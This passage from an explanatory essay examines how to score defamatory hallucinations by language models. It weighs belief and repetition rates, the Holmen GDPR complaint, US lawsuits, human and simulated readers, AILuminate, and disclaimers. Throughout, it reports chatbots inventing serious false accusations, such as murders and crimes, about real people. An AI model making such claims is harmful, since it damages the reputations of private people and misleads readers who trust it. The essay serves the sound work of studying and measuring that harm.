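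Inforrm suggests that someone in Walters' position would struggle to meet the serious harm threshold if the only reader did not believe the statement. It adds that chatbots' answers vary between users, which makes it hard to establish how many people saw a particular claim. The accountant would face both problems. To show serious harm, she might have to find an employer who read the claim and rejected her because of it, and that employer would have strong reasons not to admit it.

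### A duty that doesn't depend on belief

In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

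Holmen was the only known reader, and he knew the story was false. As far as anyone knows, nobody believed or repeated it. Defamation requires publication to someone else, so if he was the only reader, he would have no claim. A score based on whether actual readers believed or repeated the story would be zero, although few false statements about a private person could be more serious. Holmen said he was most scared that someone could read the output and believe it.

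Noyb relied instead on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which also applies in Norway. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. The rule takes the purpose of the data into account, so a fictional character who shares Holmen's name would be judged differently from an answer to a factual question. But it does not require that anyone believed the data or even read it.

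Noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust its model. By then ChatGPT could search the web for information about people and no longer produced the story about Holmen, but Noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model. It is not settled whether a model's internal numbers can count as personal data. This matters because nobody can find a false claim in those numbers and delete it.

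Disclaimers are also a weaker defence under these rules. In a 2024 report on ChatGPT, a task force of European data protection authorities wrote that users are likely to take its outputs about people as accurate, whether they are or not. It concluded that warning users about errors helps but is not enough to meet the duty of accuracy.

The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle a person to compensation. The person must have suffered some damage, though it does not have to be serious. In a later case that year, the court accepted that fear of future misuse of one's data can count as damage. European law therefore treats a company's duty to correct a false statement separately from any compensation it owes the person the statement is about. A test could likewise report separately how many false statements a model makes and how much damage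 they are likely to do.

### Is a falsehood that nobody believes still a wrong?

Some of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish a statement that one reader disbelieved from one that nobody would believe. Riehl didn't believe the accusation against Walters, but he was a journalist with the real complaint in front of him. The belief rate *b* is the probability that readers in general would believe a statement. If 30 in 100 ordinary users would have believed the same answer, *b* is 0.3, and a reliance-weighted score gives the statement considerable weight despite Riehl's doubts. The same applies to the story about Holmen. The score is near zero only for claims that almost every reader would reject.

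People may still feel that such claims wrong their subjects. One argument compares them to lies. If a neighbour tells everyone that the accountant killed her children, and nobody believes it, the neighbour has still wronged her. But much of what makes this wrong is the neighbour's malice, and nobody has shown that an AI model or its developer had any malice towards the people in these cases. (Starbuck does allege that Google deliberately engineered its AI against him, but his evidence is an answer from the AI itself.)

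A closer comparison is a driver who runs a red light and, by luck, hits nobody. The driver still acted wrongly by putting people at risk. A developer that releases a model prone to inventing murders may similarly wrong the people the model describes, even when readers don't believe it. This is a good argument against scoring a model by what happened to the people it described in a particular month. It is a weaker argument against using *b*, since the chance that readers will believe a statement is a large part of the risk.

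The strongest reason to count false statements that nobody believes may be their effect on the person described. Holmen read a false claim that he had killed his sons. Keene says he complained to Google several times about statements that anyone who knew him would have recognised as false. Even if no reader had believed the statements, finding them, reporting them and checking whether they had come back would have taken time and been upsetting.

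The content of a false statement matters a great deal, even when nobody believes it. If a chatbot claimed that the accountant was 300 years old, she would probably find it funny. If it claimed that she had killed her children, she might be distressed even if she were certain that nobody believed it. Severity can explain this difference, but belief can't, because it is zero in both cases. A test could capture this kind of wrong by counting severe false statements without weighting them by belief. It would then measure how the model treats the people it describes as well as how far it misleads its readers.

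### Why lawsuits can't produce a rate

The Volokh Conspiracy had counted nine lawsuits in US courts over allegedly defamatory AI output by June 2026. That is far too few to estimate how often models make false statements about people, and a larger number of lawsuits wouldn't make an estimate possible either.

A false statement can lead to a lawsuit only if its subject finds out about it and is willing and able to sue. Suppose models make a million damaging false statements about people in a year, one subject in 1,000 finds out, and one in 100 of those sues. That leads to 10 lawsuits. If models make only 10,000 such statements, a hundredth as many, but one subject in 10 finds out and the same share of those sues, there are still 10 lawsuits.

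The people who sue are also unusual. They include a radio host, a political activist, a television producer and a well-known musician. Strangers are more likely to ask chatbots about them than about most people, and to tell them the answer. Keene and Starbuck had the resources to keep checking and to hire lawyers. Holmen is a private person, but he found the story by asking about himself, and a non-profit group took up his complaint.

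Repetition also makes a false statement more likely to be discovered. Starbuck learned of Meta's error because a dealership posted a screenshot of it publicly. If the dealership had kept the screenshot to itself, there might have been no lawsuit. Court cases therefore probably overstate how often false statements spread, and leave out most of the cases in which a single reader caused all the harm without repeating the statement.

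The number of lawsuits also cannot be used to rank the companies by accuracy, because a company with a large audience can face more lawsuits than a rival whose model makes more errors per answer. Google is the defendant in most of the cases described here, although its Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate of any model in Artificial Analysis' results for November 2026. That model is newer than the ones behind many of the disputed answers, and the test is not about people. But Google's AI answers also appear above ordinary search results, where people who did not ask for an AI answer will read them.

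Case outcomes don't reliably show how much harm a statement did. A plaintiff may lose because nobody at the company was at fault, or win a settlement because the company wants to avoid bad publicity. Section 230, an American law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, could also cause cases to fail. Volokh argues that it will typically not protect AI companies. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, finds his argument persuasive, but the law firm Quinn Emanuel considers the question unsettled.

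Suing over an accusation can also spread it. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) repeats several of the false claims about Starbuck to explain the case. Readers also learn that he says they are false, which probably limits the damage. If the accountant sued, though, many more people could see her name next to the word "fraud" than would ever have asked a chatbot about her.

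## Whether belief and spread can be measured without distorting the result

Lawsuits can't show how often readers believe or repeat false statements. To estimate *b* and *r*, testers can instead show the statements to people, use AI models as stand-ins for people, study records of real conversations, or look for copies of a claim online.

### Experiments with human readers

Experiments on belief are cheap enough for any large AI company to run. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, draw on three surveys about false claims, with 1,571 participants in total. Each survey took 15 to 20 minutes, and paying all the participants cost about $15,000, or just under $10 a person. At that rate, it would cost about $4,800 to have 500 people judge ten statements each, which is enough for 50 judgements of each of 100 false statements.

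*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes two common measures of reliance. The *switch fraction* is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. The *weight of advice* is how far they move towards the AI's answer. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the accountant has a conviction, and a chatbot then states that she has one. If the reader now puts the chance at 60 percent, they have moved 59 of a possible 99 points, so the weight is about 0.6. This measure would detect a change even in an employer who ends up doubtful rather than convinced. It also subtracts what readers already believed, so the model isn't blamed for that.

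People in an experiment may not behave as they would at home, and this is the harder problem. Someone who sees ten accusations in a row will become suspicious, so testers have to mix in true statements. Asking people for a first opinion also makes them think about accuracy when they otherwise might not have. Participants lose nothing by being wrong, whereas an employer who hires a fraudster could lose a great deal. Testers could get closer to the real decision by asking recruiters to choose between two similar applicants, one of whom a chatbot has falsely accused.

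The experiment can also harm the person it is about. If 50 people read that a real accountant is a fraudster, telling them afterwards that it was false may not fully repair her reputation. Testers can avoid this by using invented people, as Clark and Lewandowsky did, or people who volunteer to be the subject.

These experiments say very little about *r*, because they end before anyone has had a chance to repeat the claim.

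### Simulated readers

Testing with a language model in place of human readers costs almost nothing, and no real person has to see the accusation. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 that this works is mostly discouraging.

*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* replaced the human players in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game with language models, some of which hardly responded to the agent's wording. When an agent sounded hesitant about college mathematics, people relied on it 15 percent of the time, while Phi 3.5, a small Microsoft model, relied on it 83 percent of the time. The smallest model never relied on the agent. The researchers then tried larger models and a more careful method, but the best result was still off by 22.5 percentage points on average.

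A tester who only wants to compare models might accept rates that are all too high, but would still need the differences to be right. The same model misjudged the differences in reliance between subjects, such as law and mathematics, by 8.3 points on average. Assuming no differences at all would have given an error of only 4.6 points, and the researchers estimate that repeating the experiment with new people would give about 3.5. All of these were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the best current models may do better.

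Choi and colleagues tested simulated readers on misinformation. They gave models a profile of each survey participant, including the person's attitudes and social contacts, and asked them the same questions. The simulated answers were moderately correlated with the real ones, but the models treated believing a claim and sharing it as almost the same thing:

| Correlation between belief and willingness to share | People | Simulated people |
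|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.61 | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| Climate change | 0.42 | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Pandemic politics | 0.34 | 0.74 to 0.77 |

A tester who took both *b* and *r* from these models would, in effect, measure belief twice. The models also made little use of information about social contacts, although it helped to predict what the real people believed and shared. That is a serious flaw in a method for estimating *r*, because rumours spread through people's contacts.

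Simulated people can also be too alike. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found that simulated people's answers about trust in health care clustered near the middle of the scale, and that on two questions they showed much less distrust than real people did. If simulated readers also show too little distrust of chatbots, tests that use them will overestimate *b*.

One compromise is to use a few people to correct a large number of simulated answers. The tester averages the simulated answers, then adds the average difference between real and simulated answers wherever both exist. This removes the simulation's overall bias, but it makes the estimate more precise only if the simulation predicts which real answers will be above or below average. If the correlation between real and simulated answers is *ρ*, and simulated answers are plentiful, then at best *n* people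 give as much precision as

*n* ÷ (1 − *ρ*²)

people would without the simulation. With a correlation of 0.3, 100 people are worth about 110. With 0.7, they are worth 196.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, examined whether such savings appear in practice. Their simulations imitated particular people, each of whom had answered more than 500 questions. The simulations could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which individuals differed from the average, and newer models did not reliably reduce the number of people needed. A tester cares more about differences between statements than differences between readers. Simulations might predict differences between statements better, but the results for law and mathematics give little reason to expect this.

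### Records of real conversations

AI companies already store huge numbers of conversations with real users, so they can study this data cheaply. But users rarely say in these conversations whether they believe an answer.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used an AI model to classify how people replied to chatbots in two public collections of conversations. Of 368,644 replies to answers that contained a checkable claim, 28.7 percent asked for support or disputed the answer. The other 71.3 percent do not show that users believed the answers, so they do not justify setting *b* at 0.7. Those replies came from anyone who carried on without visible doubt, including people who had checked the answer in another window. Most of the answers were also presumably right.

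Biswas and Lin also left out any answer the user didn't reply to. If an employer reads that the accountant is a fraudster and closes the chat, the record shows the accusation but not whether the employer believed it.

Outsiders seldom see a company's records. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a 2026 pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude. They used a tool that summarises groups of similar conversations instead of showing individual ones. Anthropic excluded business accounts, so an employer's questions on a company account would not have been in the sample. Anthropic staff also reviewed every summary before sharing it.

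Tools like this usually drop small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations, to protect users. That would also remove a lone false accusation against an accountant. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) demonstrated that even with this safeguard, summaries can leak private facts about users.

Another option is to recruit people who agree to share their browsing. Pew Research Center did this with 900 American adults and could see what they did after reading one of Google's AI summaries. They clicked on a link in the summary in 1 percent of visits, according to TheWrap's *Google's AI Summaries Have Chopped Article Clicks Down by Half*. The same method could show whether people who read an accusation go on to check it. But only 18 percent of the participants' 68,879 searches produced a summary, and probably none of those roughly 12,400 summaries contained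 an invented crime.

### Tracing copies

Researchers can study how a claim spreads by planting one and following it. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that a team put out information about a disease that doesn't exist, and chatbots then described it as real. An invented disease has no other source, so its later appearances are easier to trace than hostile remarks about Kevin Roose. Researchers could do the same with claims about an invented accountant, but planting a false claim about a real one would be defamation.

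Testers can only trace false statements that models have already made by searching for copies. A text search would probably miss a screenshot like the one the Harley-Davidson dealership posted, and nothing would reveal what the employer told a colleague. Testers also need to know how many people read the claim without repeating it, and they can't learn that from copies. And a database built to trace accusations against private people would endanger those people if it leaked.

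| Method | Cost | Best use | Privacy problem | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | Thousands of dollars | Comparing *b* between statements | Participants read accusations about real people | Real stakes, and nearly all repetition |
| Simulated readers | Almost nothing | Trying out questions before a human study | Few | Social contacts, and sharing without belief |
| Conversation records | Low for the company, high for outsiders | Finding what people ask and who sees the answers | Chats contain users' secrets | Silent belief, and anything outside the chat |
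| Tracing copies | Varies with the search | A minimum figure for public spread | Gathers accusations in one place | Private conversations, and belief |

Human experiments are the only one of these methods that measures belief directly, and none of the four gives a good estimate of *r*.

### How much the uncertainty matters

In the earlier example, Model A made 40 false statements per 1,000 answers and misled 10 people, while Model B made 15 and misled 24. Those totals assumed exact values for *b* and *r*. Suppose instead that a tester knows only that Model B's *b* is between 0.4 and 0.8 and its *r* between 0.1 and 0.5. The number of people it misleads is 15 × *b* ÷ (1 − *r*):

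| | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0.4 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 12 |
| *b* = 0.6 | 10 | 12.9 | 18 |
| *b* = 0.8 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 24 |

Model B could mislead a third fewer people than Model A or well over twice as many, so the ranking isn't settled. Model A's figures are uncertain too. If its *b* and *r* were each between 0.1 and 0.3, it would mislead between 4.4 and 17.1 people.

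The tester can compare the two models without knowing *r* by assuming it is the same for both, which is reasonable without evidence to the contrary. With a *b* of 0.2, Model A misleads 8 first readers, and Model B misleads more if its *b* is above 8 ÷ 15, or about 0.53.

So the tester has to find out whether *b* is above or below 0.53, and recruiting more readers will help only up to a point, because some false statements are more convincing than others. If *b* varies between Model B's statements with a standard deviation of 0.15, an average over 15 statements is uncertain by about 8 percentage points in either direction, even with a million readers. Testing 60 statements would halve that uncertainty, but the tester would have to ask the model about four times as many questions to collect them.

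### Accusations too rare to find

Measuring belief and spread is much harder when the false statements are rare. Suppose a model invents a crime in 1 of every 100,000 answers about people. A tester who checks 10,000 answers has about a 90 percent chance of finding no cases.

If the rate of invented crimes is *p*, the probability of finding none in 10,000 answers is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. A tester who finds none can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. That limit is thirty times the true rate of 1 in 100,000. For a chatbot that gives a million answers about people a day, the limit would allow 300 invented crimes a day when the true number is 10.

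To rule out a rate of accusations above 1 in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 answers without a single accusation. People can't read that many, so an AI grader would have to screen them first. At that rate, a grader that wrongly flagged 1 answer in 1,000 would raise about 300 false alarms for every three actual accusations, and someone would have to check every flagged answer.

Counting severe errors has the same difficulty, but weighting them by belief makes it worse, because the tester needs enough accusations to show to readers. If 1 in 100,000 answers contained such an accusation, collecting 50 would take about 5 million answers.

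A tester can find more false statements by asking risky questions, such as those about whistleblowers or people who share a name with a criminal, or those that add "scam" after a person's name. But the resulting rate won't apply to ordinary use unless the tester knows how often users ask such questions, which the tester can learn only from the company's records.

### How AILuminate handles defamation

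AILuminate, a safety test from the non-profit association MLCommons, covers 12 hazards, including defamation. An answer fails if it is both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). The official test has 1,000 confidential defamation prompts. A group of AI models judges the answers, and the score is the percentage that fail.

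This method counts errors that reach a minimum severity. A wrong graduation year normally wouldn't count, but a false claim that the accountant is rude to clients could count as much as a false claim that she killed a client. The count doesn't depend on whether people believe or repeat a claim, and Ghosh and colleagues note that they didn't develop their list of hazards to assess the risk of actual harm.

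A model gets the top grade, "Excellent", if no more than 0.1 percent of its answers fail. On 1,000 defamation prompts, that allows one failure. But even a model with no failures could have a true failure rate of up to 0.3 percent, so the test is too small to show that a model deserves the top grade for defamation. The AI judges also make mistakes, more often failing a harmless answer than passing a harmful one, and the resulting uncertainty can span several grades.

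The prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users, some of whom offer an excuse such as being a safety researcher. They poorly match the cases in which people have been harmed. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, for example, just asked ChatGPT who he was. Ghosh and colleagues explain that using real people's prompts would have been almost impossible, partly because of privacy.

The words "verifiably false" could also let through many accusations against private people. A judge can look up whether a senator has been to prison, but may find no evidence either way about an accountant. The guidelines favour treating truly ambiguous content as harmless.

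MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists overall grades for 15 systems, all now old. Four were graded "Very Good" and none "Excellent". Each grade combines all 12 hazards, so a good grade doesn't mean that a model rarely defames people.

### Disclaimers in place of corrections

One objection to weighting by belief is that developers could improve their scores by adding disclaimers without correcting the errors. Some tests that ignore belief already have this weakness. AILuminate passes legal, medical and financial advice that comes with a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is true. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, define a hallucination as a statement without qualifying language. Under that definition, a statement that the accountant "may" have been convicted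 would not count as a hallucination.

If testers measure belief with real readers, developers can't improve their scores by adding a disclaimer that doesn't change what readers believe. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students advice that contradicted their diagnoses. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time with a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and 15.3 percent without it. The trial was small enough that it could have missed a moderate effect, and the students gave the advice little weight even without the warning. Still, a developer could not count on that warning to improve its score.

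A developer could improve a model's score by making it sound unsure about everything. People in the trivia game rarely relied on answers that opened hesitantly, so a model that always hesitated would probably mislead far fewer people without being any more accurate. But its users would also stop believing its true statements. Testers can catch this by also measuring belief in true statements and lowering a model's score when that belief falls.

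Developers can also exploit chance. Norman and colleagues recall a 2015 contest in which one team submitted 200 models for scoring, more than all the other entrants combined. If each estimate of *b* has a standard error of 4 percentage points, a company that runs the experiment 20 times and publishes its best result would look about 7 points better than it is, on average. Having an independent tester run the experiment once would prevent that.

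Measurements of belief can also go out of date. AI companies have dropped many of their medical disclaimers, and a researcher quoted in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* thinks this may be a way to win users' trust. If a company dropped its disclaimers the day after a test, *b* might rise even though the model hadn't changed.

### When one reader is enough

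Weighting errors by reach can leave those about private people with almost no effect on the score. Suppose 10,000 people read a false claim that a film star has a criminal conviction, and 10 percent believe it. One employer reads the same claim about an accountant applying for a job, and is 80 percent likely to believe it. The star's case counts as 1,000 believers and the accountant's as 0.8, even though the accountant may not get the job and the star will probably keep working.

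Testers could solve most of this problem by assuming one reader per answer, and more of it by also leaving out *r*. The accountant's case would then count for 0.8 and the star's for 0.1. But the score would no longer measure how many people a model misleads, which was the main reason to weight by belief and repetition. Testers could instead score private people separately, so that cases about famous people can't outweigh theirs.

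### Readers' prejudices

Readers may find an accusation more believable because of whom it is about. Suppose they believe a false accusation of theft 60 percent of the time when the accused person's name sounds foreign to them and 30 percent when it doesn't. If errors are weighted by belief, the same falsehood counts as twice as bad when the name sounds foreign.

Supporters can reply that the weighting reflects prejudice without endorsing it, because a false accusation against someone with a foreign-sounding name is twice as likely to do damage. They can add that the score gives developers more reason to protect the people whom prejudice hurts most. But the score also gives less weight to accusations against everyone else. A model that falsely accuses 15 people with familiar names would mislead 4.5 readers on average, while one that accuses 10 people with foreign-sounding names would mislead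 6. The first model would look safer even though it made 50% more false accusations, and all 15 people it accused had the same claim to accuracy as the other 10.

A tester can show readers the same statement with different names and apply the highest belief rate to every name. The totals then become 9 and 6, and the model with more accusations scores worse. This method needs human readers, because simulated readers may reproduce stereotypes from their training text in ways that don't match what people think.

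### Whose fault is a false belief?

If a score improves when readers are careful, a company could blame a poor score on careless readers. Courts have not always accepted that kind of argument. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. But courts have punished lawyers who filed citations invented by AI systems without checking them, so a reader with a professional duty to check can share the blame.

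In both of those examples, the reader had a chance to check. The accountant has none, because she doesn't know that the employer has asked about her. The employer may have been careless, but that is a matter between the employer and the AI company, and it doesn't reduce the harm to her. A belief rate measures how often readers believe false statements. It is like a count of accidents at a junction, which engineers can use to redesign the junction without first deciding which drivers were careless.

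### Three ways to report the results

Testers could publish the raw error rate beside the weighted score. This takes no extra testing, since they need the errors to calculate the score, and it shows when a developer is relying on disclaimers, because the weighted score improves while the error rate stays the same. Publishing both does little for private people if famous people dominate both figures. Companies may also quote whichever figure makes them look better, or neither. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all leading developers publish results on capability tests, but few publish results on responsible AI tests.

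A limit on severe falsehoods would protect private people better. A model might fail, for example, if it invents a crime in more than 1 in 10,000 answers about people, no matter who reads the answers or whether anyone believes them, so readers' prejudices and disclaimers wouldn't affect the result. But testers would have to agree on which statements are severe, and the AI judges in Wang's study often disagreed about this. Testers would also need 30,000 answers with no invented crimes to be 95 percent confident that a model meets the limit, or about 47,000 answers if they found one. They also couldn't use the limit to rank two models that both pass.

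A single weighted score also looks more precise than it is, which testers can correct by reporting a range. A tester might report, for example, that Model A misleads between 4 and 17 people per 1,000 answers and Model B between 7 and 24. Because these ranges overlap, someone choosing between the models still can't tell which one misleads more people. They would learn more if the tester also reported the point at which the ranking changes. For example, if claims from both models spread equally and readers believe a fifth of Model A's false statements, Model B misleads more people if readers believe more than 53 percent of its false statements.
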